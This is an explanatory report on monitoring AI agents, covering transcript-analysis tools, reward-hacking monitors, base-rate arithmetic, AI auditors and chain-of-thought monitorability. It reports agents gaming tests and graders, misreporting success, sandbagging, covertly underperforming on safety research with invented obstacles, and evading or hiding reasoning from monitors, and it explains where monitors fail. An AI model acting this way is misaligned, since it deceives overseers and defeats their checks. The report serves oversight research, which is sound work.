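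Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of artificial conversations, which covered harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between categories and partly to the models' evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the test conversations. A safety team would still have to plan for lower accuracy on the material it cares about most. All of these tests used chats, and an agent's transcript can be hundreds of times longer than the 1,000 tokens assumed in the cost estimate.

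### How summaries and pictures mislead

Clio's groups depend on the question that its first stage answers about each conversation. Tamkin and colleagues note that asking about a conversation's topic produces different groups than asking about the user's prompting style. Suppose an analyst applies the same method to a thousand runs of the billing agent and asks what task the agent was given in each. A run in which the agent rewrote a test to accept the double charge will be grouped with runs in which it fixed the bug, because the task was the same. If the analyst asks which files the agent changed and why, the two kinds of run may fall into separate groups, but the analyst has to suspect that the changed files matter before looking at the map.

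The boundaries on such a map are partly artificial. Tamkin and colleagues found that types of conversation form a continuum, and k-means divides it into however many groups the analyst requests. Flattening the groups onto a screen distorts them further. At most three points on a flat surface can be equally far apart, so a map of four equally dissimilar groups must place some closer together than others, and those will look related when they aren't. Pictures of a network's internals, which a later section covers, have a similar problem.

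A summary keeps what the summariser finds notable. Clio's most common summarising error was to leave out some of the user's requests in long conversations about several subjects, though it typically kept the more harmful ones. This bias helps if the summariser recognises the harm. In a run of 300 commands, the summariser may treat a single unusual one as a minor detail and record only that the agent fixed the bug and all tests passed.

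The agent also supplies much of the text that the summariser reads. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss misuse if users misrepresent their purpose or spread the misuse across requests to several models. An agent could do the same. If it describes the altered test as a correction to an outdated expectation, the summary may repeat that description. Citations give limited protection because they let a reviewer check that a quoted passage exists, but don't show what the summariser passed over. AI readers also made errors in a real investigation that a later section describes.

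Even a careful reader needs a definition of what to look for, and people do not always agree on one. A Transluce talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. If two analysts define sycophancy differently, their scanners will give different rates for the same transcripts, and each scanner could still score well against its own author's labels.

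### Strategies that fit no category

Suppose two agents coordinate by leaving messages in the comments of a shared file. AgentSeer has node types for agents, tools and two kinds of memory, so its component graph would probably show two agents using a file tool and nothing unusual between them. Entropy would hardly change, and a refusal scanner would correctly find no refusals. Clio would assign the runs to the nearest group, because k-means puts every run in a group, and that group's title would describe its ordinary members.

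These tools can also miss rare strategies. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards small groups of chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in such systems, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. Anthropic does not apply the minimum in safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is still not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. In an example in Transluce's *Docent Agent*, Docent looks for failures that are "actionable" and "prevalent". These criteria suit a developer who is improving a product, but they exclude an act of sabotage that happened once.

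The best reply to these worries is that AI readers can search without a fixed list, and have already found things this way that nobody had told them to look for. Clio turned up a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff looked into the accounts, they found a coordinated operation and removed it. The pattern showed up in the compressed record, though a person reading the full conversations one at a time would have had little chance of noticing it. Tamkin and colleagues add that simple text matching would have missed several of the abuses they found.

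Analysts can also design a scanner to catch behaviour they did not anticipate. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category, in which the model describes what it found, and running several detection methods so that people can examine where the results disagree. In their own study, the results included agents that gave up and claimed the exercise was unsolvable or the test environment was broken. The definition of indirect refusal had not mentioned this behaviour, so the team extended the definition to cover it.

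People can also search without categories by reading randomly chosen transcripts, but finding rare behaviour this way takes a lot of reading. If one run in a thousand contains some strange behaviour, a person who reads 100 random transcripts has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Dubois and colleagues recommend adding transcripts that look suspicious, such as successful runs with very few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. This improves the odds of finding problems that leave such signs.

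For today's agents, the reply is fairly convincing when a behaviour recurs and a reader can describe it in ordinary language. The keyword operation, for example, involved many accounts, and the agents that gave up wrote down their excuse. The reply is less convincing for an agent that can plan beyond its readers' understanding, because the readers might read every step and find each one ordinary. Developers can use stronger models as readers as they become available, which should help as long as the readers keep pace with the agents. But Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes favour text written by themselves or by similar models, so the strongest available reader may be a poor choice if it is closely related to the agent under study.

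## Flagging bad behaviour automatically

Clio and Docent help people study runs that have already finished. A monitor is a narrower tool that scores single actions or whole runs and raises an alarm when one looks bad. Many tests of monitors focus on reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score on a task by defeating the task's purpose. The billing agent does this if it rewrites a test to accept the double charge.

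### What a monitor reads and returns

The monitor is usually a language model with a carefully written prompt. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the prompt has five parts: a general description of reward hacking, a paragraph on how the task's evaluation works, a list of ways to manipulate an evaluation, a scale from 0 to 10, and the agent's prompt and response. The paragraph on the evaluation leaves out the task's specific loophole. This makes the test more realistic, because an operator seldom knows which loophole an agent will find.

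Other monitors give their answers in different forms. The monitor in *RH-Detect* (2026) is prompted to write out its reasoning and then give a probability, from 0 to 100%, that the user would want the transcript flagged. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) numbers every command in the transcript and has the monitor list the numbers of those that carry out the hack, so a reviewer knows where to look. The prompt also tells the monitor not to continue the agent's session or confess to the agent's misdeeds. The judge in *BAITBENCH* (2026) first decides whether an improvement was genuine, citing its evidence, and classifies the type of hack only if it finds one.

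The evidence a monitor receives matters as much as its prompt. BAITBENCH's judges receive the agent's record of reading and writing files, its calls to the evaluator, its final program, its written results and a fresh calculation of its scores. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compares monitors given only the task and the agent's final report with monitors also given the host computer's complete log of actions and results. The paper marks everything the agent wrote as untrusted, since an agent could put instructions to the monitor in its report.

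That study also separates cheating from honest failure. An agent that made a real attempt and wrongly believes it succeeded can look much like one that faked its result, and a more capable monitor was better at telling them apart. The study counts attempts to cheat as cheating even if they didn't raise the score, because the monitor's job is to flag the attempt. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, which the next section covers.

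### Setting the threshold

The monitor flags a case when its score for that case reaches a threshold. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

Suppose an operator has 200 runs that people have checked and found harmless. The monitor gives 3 of them a 9 or 10, 7 an 8, and 15 a 7. A threshold of 8 would flag 10 of the 200, a false alarm rate of 5%, while a threshold of 7 would flag 25, or 12.5%. An operator who can tolerate 5% chooses 8, then tests the monitor on runs known to be bad to see what it detects at that threshold.

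*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also aims for 5%, using held-out examples. It sets a separate threshold for each judge in each task environment, because one judge's 8 may correspond to another's 6. For the same reason, a threshold that suits one agent may be wrong for its successor.

A monitor's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Operators therefore need a rule for combining the verdicts on individual actions into a verdict on the run. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model labels actions as benign, suspicious or malicious, and a run counts as detected if it has one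 malicious label or three suspicious ones.

### What happens to a flagged case

The safest arrangement is to hold each action until the monitor has scored it, and block it if the score is too high. But the agent then has to wait for every score, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

Some of the largest developers review their coding agents' work afterwards. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis of these arrangements by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a review about 30 minutes later. Anthropic's multi-layered pipeline leaves people with roughly thirty summaries a week to read. A risk score can arrive after colleagues have merged the agent's code into the main program.

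A person who receives an alarm also needs time to act on it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that used DNS, the internet's address directory, to reach an external chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. An agent that issues one command every ten seconds would issue 900 in that time.

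In benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), an agent can lose its score because of a flag. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of PaperBench, where a judge searches the logs for forbidden web addresses and marks the runs it finds for review and disqualification. A reviewer can settle such a case by looking at the address. Other flags need an expert to review them. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents check new clients. If a monitor flags one of the agents' decisions, the reviewer has to work out whether it was a defensible judgement or discrimination.

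### The base-rate problem

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually bad, depends on the two rates above and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are bad. If d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, then

precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are bad, and its monitor catches 98% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, the monitor raises 9.8 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.1%, or one true alarm in a thousand. At five minutes each, the alarms take 834 hours a day to review, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. A reviewer who handles 96 alarms in an eight-hour shift has to recognise a genuine one that appears only about once every ten or eleven working days.

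The same monitor looks excellent when bad behaviour is common:

| Bad actions per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 490,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 19,600 | 9,800 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Ordinary cheating by agents belongs near the top of this table. CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-Sol reached its answers without doing the work in half its runs, and Claude Sonnet did so in about one run in eight. The researchers checked by hand all 49 GPT-Sol runs and all 14 Sonnet runs that their detector had flagged, and confirmed every verdict.

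They then inserted correct answers into runs that the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing the agent had done could account for the answer, and 2 of 45 in which the agent's code had produced it. That is a false alarm rate of about 4%, higher than in the million-action example, so the detector's verdicts were reliable largely because the models cheated so often.

Agents in everyday use misbehave less often than agents on tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success in around 2% each. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests were converted. At a base rate of 2%, a monitor with the rates above would raise two true alarms for every false one, which a review team could handle.

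The difficulty is therefore greatest for rare and serious acts such as deliberate sabotage, and nobody knows how often these occur. If ten actions in a million are bad, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about one in 100,000, without missing any more bad actions, to make half of all alarms genuine. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, it would have to run the monitor on about 300,000 actions known to be harmless and get no false alarms.

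Researchers often report a monitor's quality as an AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC doesn't account for how rare bad cases are, so when they are very rare, even a monitor with a high AUC can flag far more harmless cases than bad ones.

Monitors for rare harms are also hard to keep in place. Help Net Security notes that organisations tend to remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. A rule against an act that happens once in ten years would look useless for most of that time, even if it worked perfectly.

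### What a second monitor changes and costs

The company can send every flagged action to a second, stricter monitor before a person sees it. Suppose this monitor confirms 90% of the bad actions it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 8.8 true alarms and 100 false ones a day. Reviewing them takes nine hours a day instead of 834, and precision rises to 8%. But the company misses about one more bad action a day, and its overall detection rate falls from 98% to 88%.

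The 1% figure is probably optimistic. The first monitor has already wrongly flagged every harmless action that reaches the second, and two similar models with similar prompts are likely to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor wrongly confirms 20% of these harmless actions, 2,000 false alarms remain and people need 167 hours a day to review them. A second monitor is more useful if it has different evidence, such as a record of system calls, but it still can't catch bad actions that the first monitor missed.

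The second monitor adds little computing because it reads only about 1% of the actions. Even if it uses 20 times as much computing per action as the first, the total for monitoring rises by only about 20%. A company can save more by using a first stage that needs very little computing and running the language model only on the actions that stage flags.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* measures this trade-off on OpenAgentSafety, a set of safe and unsafe agent runs. The lightweight first stage, called a gate, uses rules to determine when to call the language model.

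| Setup | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Model audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a gate | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by about 70% and halved the false alarms, but it missed about nine more unsafe runs in every hundred. The untuned gate was worse than no gate on both kinds of error. Tuning changed the language model's prompt as well as the gate's rules, so the drop in false alarms may not be due to the gate alone.

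Companies that check a model's output in real time have reduced their costs in a similar way. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are programs that check a model's output for violations of the company's policies. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the classifiers originally added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and now add about 1%. On an annual computing bill of $100 million, the extra cost would fall from $23 million to about $1 million. Anthropic achieved this by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive analysis only on the small share it flags.

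A monitor for agents may need more computation than that, because an action's meaning can depend on everything before it. Suppose a run has 100 actions of 500 tokens each, or 50,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every action processes about 2.5 million tokens, unless its software can reuse earlier computation. If it reads the record only after every tenth action, it processes 275,000 tokens, but the agent may take up to nine more actions after a bad one before the monitor reads it.

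Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, so an agent that checks loan applications would get more monitoring than one that summarises meetings. If bad actions are also more common in riskier work, concentrating monitoring there raises the base rate of bad actions among the cases checked, and so raises precision, the share of flags that are correct. But the operator has to know which tasks are risky, and an agent that can write code may turn a minor task into a risky one.

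### How well AI auditors read agent logs

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), Hall and Thompson tested language models as auditors of agents' logs. They used MALT, a collection of METR transcripts of leading models working on two sets of test tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. Human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour in the transcripts. Hall and Thompson also used a collection of risky actions by agents working for ordinary users. The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested before, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

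With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of the reward hacking and that detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71 to 81%.

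In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a coding contest. It discovered that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the scoring function so that every answer passed. The evidence was very clear because o3 also wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

The sandbagging results are weaker evidence about real agents. Hall and Thompson explain that such cases typically come from telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning, and OpenTools describes all the sandbagging cases as synthetic. A model that is ordered to underperform may leave different traces from one that decides to, and nobody knows which is easier to catch.

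OpenTools puts the burden on reviewers at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. An auditor that catches 98% of bad logs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would produce that ratio if about 3% of the logs were bad. If ten logs in a million were bad, the same auditor would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each real catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every serious case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that an analyst who knows an auditor's error rates can correct for them. If the auditor flags a share s of the logs, the estimated base rate is

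b = (s − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the auditor flags 8% of all logs, catches 98% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones (its false alarm rate). Then about 3.2% of the logs are bad, since (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) ≈ 0.032. The analyst can calculate this without knowing which flagged logs are bad. This method fails for very rare acts, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate shifts the estimate by about 1,000 cases per million logs.

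Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. An operator who upgrades a monitor to the latest model should check that it will still label logs.

### Harm that a monitor does not understand

A monitor has to recognise harm in an action it may not understand, such as a technical choice that looks reasonable but ruins an experiment.

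*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested auditors on 33 such cases. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each audited every transcript twice, and each at least partly identified the sabotage in 17. Human auditors also found 17 when three to six audits of each transcript were pooled. With half credit for partial answers, Astra scored 42.4%, Fable 5.1 scored 45.5% and the humans scored 47.0%. The models could not run experiments to check suspected sabotage, but their individual reports were probably better than individual human ones.

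This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace scarce experts with cheaper auditors, but both kinds of auditor missed almost half of the sabotage. According to the study, the auditors' AUROC, which measures how well they separated sabotaged from honest work, would be too low if sabotage were rarer. A 98% detection rate for reward hacking is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor will detect subtler harm.

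A monitor might be unable to interpret many of a superintelligent agent's actions. The operator could have it flag all of them, but if they made up 5% of a million actions a day, people would receive 50,000 alarms a day, mostly about harmless work that they couldn't interpret either. If the monitor instead let these actions through, the agent could hide harm in them.

A monitor can detect a forbidden result without understanding the plan behind it. For example, a bank can block any transfer above a limit, and a monitor can flag any attempt to edit a log. Such rules require few resources and will probably remain useful however capable agents become. But they cover only harms that somebody has thought to forbid, and they fail if the agent reaches the same end through permitted steps, such as splitting one large transfer into many small ones.

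Results from recent models give some support to both sides. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a UK AISI report, found that monitors that see only actions detected recent models less often than earlier ones but caught nearly all of the most complex attempts, according to an account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Complex attempts may be easier to catch because they need more unusual steps, each of which can raise an alarm, but a more capable agent might find a simpler route.

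A monitor also has to receive an agent's actions before it can flag them. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that an outside review published in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched them, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Developers can improve the monitor along with the agent. The sabotage study suggests that AI auditors could do better by running many independent audits and inspecting abandoned experiments as well as finished ones. It also warns that people must then either trust the auditors or design the system to stay safe if an auditor is untrustworthy. A later section discusses how far a weaker overseer can check a stronger agent.

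However, improvements to the monitor tend to come late. Help Net Security points out that a new model behaves differently as soon as it is deployed, but its monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until someone updates them. The threshold also becomes outdated, because operators set it using harmless runs from existing agents. If a new agent solves ordinary tasks in unfamiliar ways, the false alarm rate may jump, and an operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms will also miss more real harm.

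## Reading the agent's written reasoning

A monitor that can read an agent's chain of thought (CoT) may find the agent's purpose spelled out there, rather than having to infer it from actions alone. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests in which a model looks for sabotage in other agents' records. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 56% of the sabotage from actions alone and 99% when it could also read the reasoning.

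This advantage lasts only as long as models need to write out long reasoning and do so in language people understand. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that they need to write it out less than they used to.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of stages, called layers. Each layer uses results from the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model chooses a token, which becomes input to the first layer when the model computes the next one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that results from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the tokens the model chooses.

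Suppose a toy model with 20 layers works out a customer's balance for each day of a 31-day month. Each day's charge depends on the previous day's balance, and each layer can handle one day. The model reaches day 20 at its top layer and has no layers left for the other 11 days. If it writes down the balance for day 20, that number enters at the bottom layer and the model can continue to day 31. Anyone reading the text can also see the day-20 balance.

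In this simplified picture, a model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out a chain of at most about L × T dependent steps. If it answers with a single token, it can carry out only about L steps, however long the question is. A real layer can do more than one step, and models learn shortcuts that replace a long chain with parallel computation, so researchers have to find a real model's limit by experiment.

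Extra text can also improve a model's answers without revealing anything about its reasoning to a reader. When researchers added 500 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) to each question they gave Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, its score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers probably let the network do more computation in parallel, but a monitor reading them would have learned nothing about the solution.

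The way reasoning models are trained gives monitors another reason to read the chain of thought. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and whatever led to a good result is strengthened. If developers grade only the final answer, training doesn't directly reward reasoning that looks respectable. The chain of thought can then contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning.

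Models write their reasoning in readable English because they learned from an enormous amount of human text before reinforcement learning began. But nothing in the architecture forces the words to keep their ordinary meaning, so a model could in principle use them as a private code.

### What a model must write and what it happens to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. A model has to write out its reasoning when a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate text, but it may also do so out of habit on an easier problem.

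The billing agent would need almost no reasoning to change a test so that it accepts the double charge. If it first writes "I'll just change the expected value", a monitor can detect the plan, but only because the agent has a habit of writing such things down, which further training might remove. To hide a flaw from several reviewers over many weeks, an agent would have to anticipate what each of them checks. If that takes more steps than the network can perform internally, the agent has to do some of the planning in its written reasoning.

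Researchers can test whether a model needs written reasoning for a task by forbidding that reasoning and checking whether the model still succeeds. If it does, a chain of thought with no sign of a bad plan is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the model could have made one without writing it down.

The habit of writing down intentions has already proved unreliable. When UK AISI tested leading models on computer-security exercises, the models did not flag their cheating in their reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. UK AISI suggests that some of them may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. A model that doesn't classify an action as cheating won't write down an intention to cheat, so a monitor that searches for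 that intention will miss the action.

Even when a model must write out some of its reasoning to complete a difficult task, the text might contain only the harmless part while the model works out the rest internally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. An agent authorized to move a company's money, for example, could cause a disaster in one step.

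### How readable reasoning could disappear

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes four ways in which developers could lose this source of information, mostly without intending to.

More reinforcement learning might make the agent's written reasoning drift away from English. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't penalize abbreviations or odd phrasing, and earlier experiments with smaller systems produced this kind of drift.

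Developers might also grade the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or to remove offensive content. If they penalise a model for writing "Let's hack", it may stop hacking or may hack without writing the phrase. Grading might also teach models to reason more safely, so the paper recommends research on the trade-off rather than opposing all such grading.

Pressure can also reach the reasoning indirectly. The same network weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look better may do the same to the reasoning. Over several generations of models, developers who use the chain of thought to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks might favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal loopholes.

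Finally, developers might adopt architectures that perform long chains of steps internally. This would remove the model's need to write the steps down, whereas the other three changes affect what it writes or how.

### How researchers score monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tries to put numbers on the property. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor recognises multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. With detection rate d and false alarm rate f, that is

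score = d(1 − f)

A monitor that catches 98% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest work scores 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. Like AUC, the score doesn't depend on how often cheating occurs, so it is useful for comparing models but not for predicting how many alarms will be false.

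The paper uses three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers make a change to the prompt that may affect the model's answer, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether it influenced the model. In a process test, the monitor has to identify how the model reached its answer. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to determine whether the result has a certain property, such as a deliberate flaw.

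Reinforcement learning at the scale developers then used did not make reasoning materially harder to monitor, which was reassuring given the fear of drift. Longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, so a developer can make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can perform about as well, but it needs more computation in total.

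The researchers also paired strong agents with weaker monitors. The monitors did better when they used more computation on each case, and this helped more when they could read the chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning about them helped further.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, calls this work a valuable step forward but objects that only the outcome-property tests focus on detecting harmful actions. A monitor might detect that a hint changed an exam answer and still miss sabotage. The tests also measured models from 2025, and later models have weakened both reasons for trusting written reasoning.

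### Problems solved without written working

The need to write shrinks as models solve harder problems in their heads, so to speak. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They collect problems with known or estimated human solving times, tell the model to answer immediately, and check that it produced no reasoning tokens. Then they fit a curve of the form

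p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

According to The Stack, a technology news site, the UK's AI minister said UK AISI found in tests that Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning. In their December 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues concluded more generally that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated in May.

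*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broad set of problems, including logic puzzles, programming and science questions. It found that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, consistent with a UK AISI estimate of 30 minutes based only on mathematics. The corresponding estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

These numbers are very uncertain. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of problems, which left too few failures to show where its ability runs out. A direct fit to the 31 sets with very short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with almost no upper bound. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of problems, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. Other assumptions about the imaginary problems gave central estimates from 13 minutes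 to 1.6 hours.

The fitted curve is also shallow, with k at about 0.55. It implies an 80% chance of success on a problem that takes a person a minute and a half and a 26% chance on one that takes two hours. The estimate of about 19 minutes therefore doesn't mean that Astra needs text for every longer problem.

Direct comparisons are better evidence of the change:

| Test without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
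|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The lookup test is the most similar to the toy billing model, because each answer determines the next lookup. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. The researchers gave Astra a different prompt from the other models to stop it from reasoning in writing, but they doubt this affected the comparison much.

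Readers of the study disagreed about the danger. One commented that a person can decide to look for an escape route and find harmless-looking ways to explore it in far less than 15 minutes. This reader added that an agent could repeat such thoughts throughout a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to plan an ambitious project or evade good monitors, provided AI companies are moderately competent. He found the trend more alarming than the current level.

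The architecture supports part of that reply. A standard transformer can do a little unwritten reasoning at every token, but a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. A long secret plan would therefore have to leave traces there, though possibly in disguised form. Whether a reader could detect the plan would then depend heavily on how well the model can disguise its reasoning.

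### Control over the text, and what OpenAI reports

In the November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that monitoring works because transformers need text for difficult tasks and because models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to.

OpenAI and several universities measured this difficulty with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks in which a model is told to solve a problem while changing how it reasons, for instance by avoiding a certain word. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models followed such instructions in 0.1 to 15.4% of cases. Six months later, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The figure was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5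 Thinking.

A model that can control its written reasoning doesn't necessarily use that ability to deceive anyone. But monitoring Astra depends more on the model choosing not to hide its thinking, because it is more capable of doing so than earlier models were.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, the model could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside text about something else, which is called steganography. It infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is reasonable, but the results on unwritten reasoning suggest that many more tasks now belong in that group.

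OpenAI emphasises that it got these results largely by instructing Astra to evade monitoring. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes passages of the system card that also report a decline on OpenAI's standard tests, which compare how much incriminating information different models put in their reasoning. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning after OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring the text. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning tokens.

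A later OpenAI finding is more troubling because nobody had told the model to hide anything. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of how its researchers noticed that, when working on safety research, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

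OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed only in their framing. Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when the prompt presented a task as research on AI capabilities, and about 10% when the prompt called it safety research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks Astra may treat the tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly. Even if he is right, the monitors didn't detect that the work was about a third worse than it could have been, and the written reasoning didn't reveal the cause.

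OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes fewer incriminating sentences would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

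The decline seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version of Astra is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter, but acknowledges that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

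Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives a developer's explanation. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

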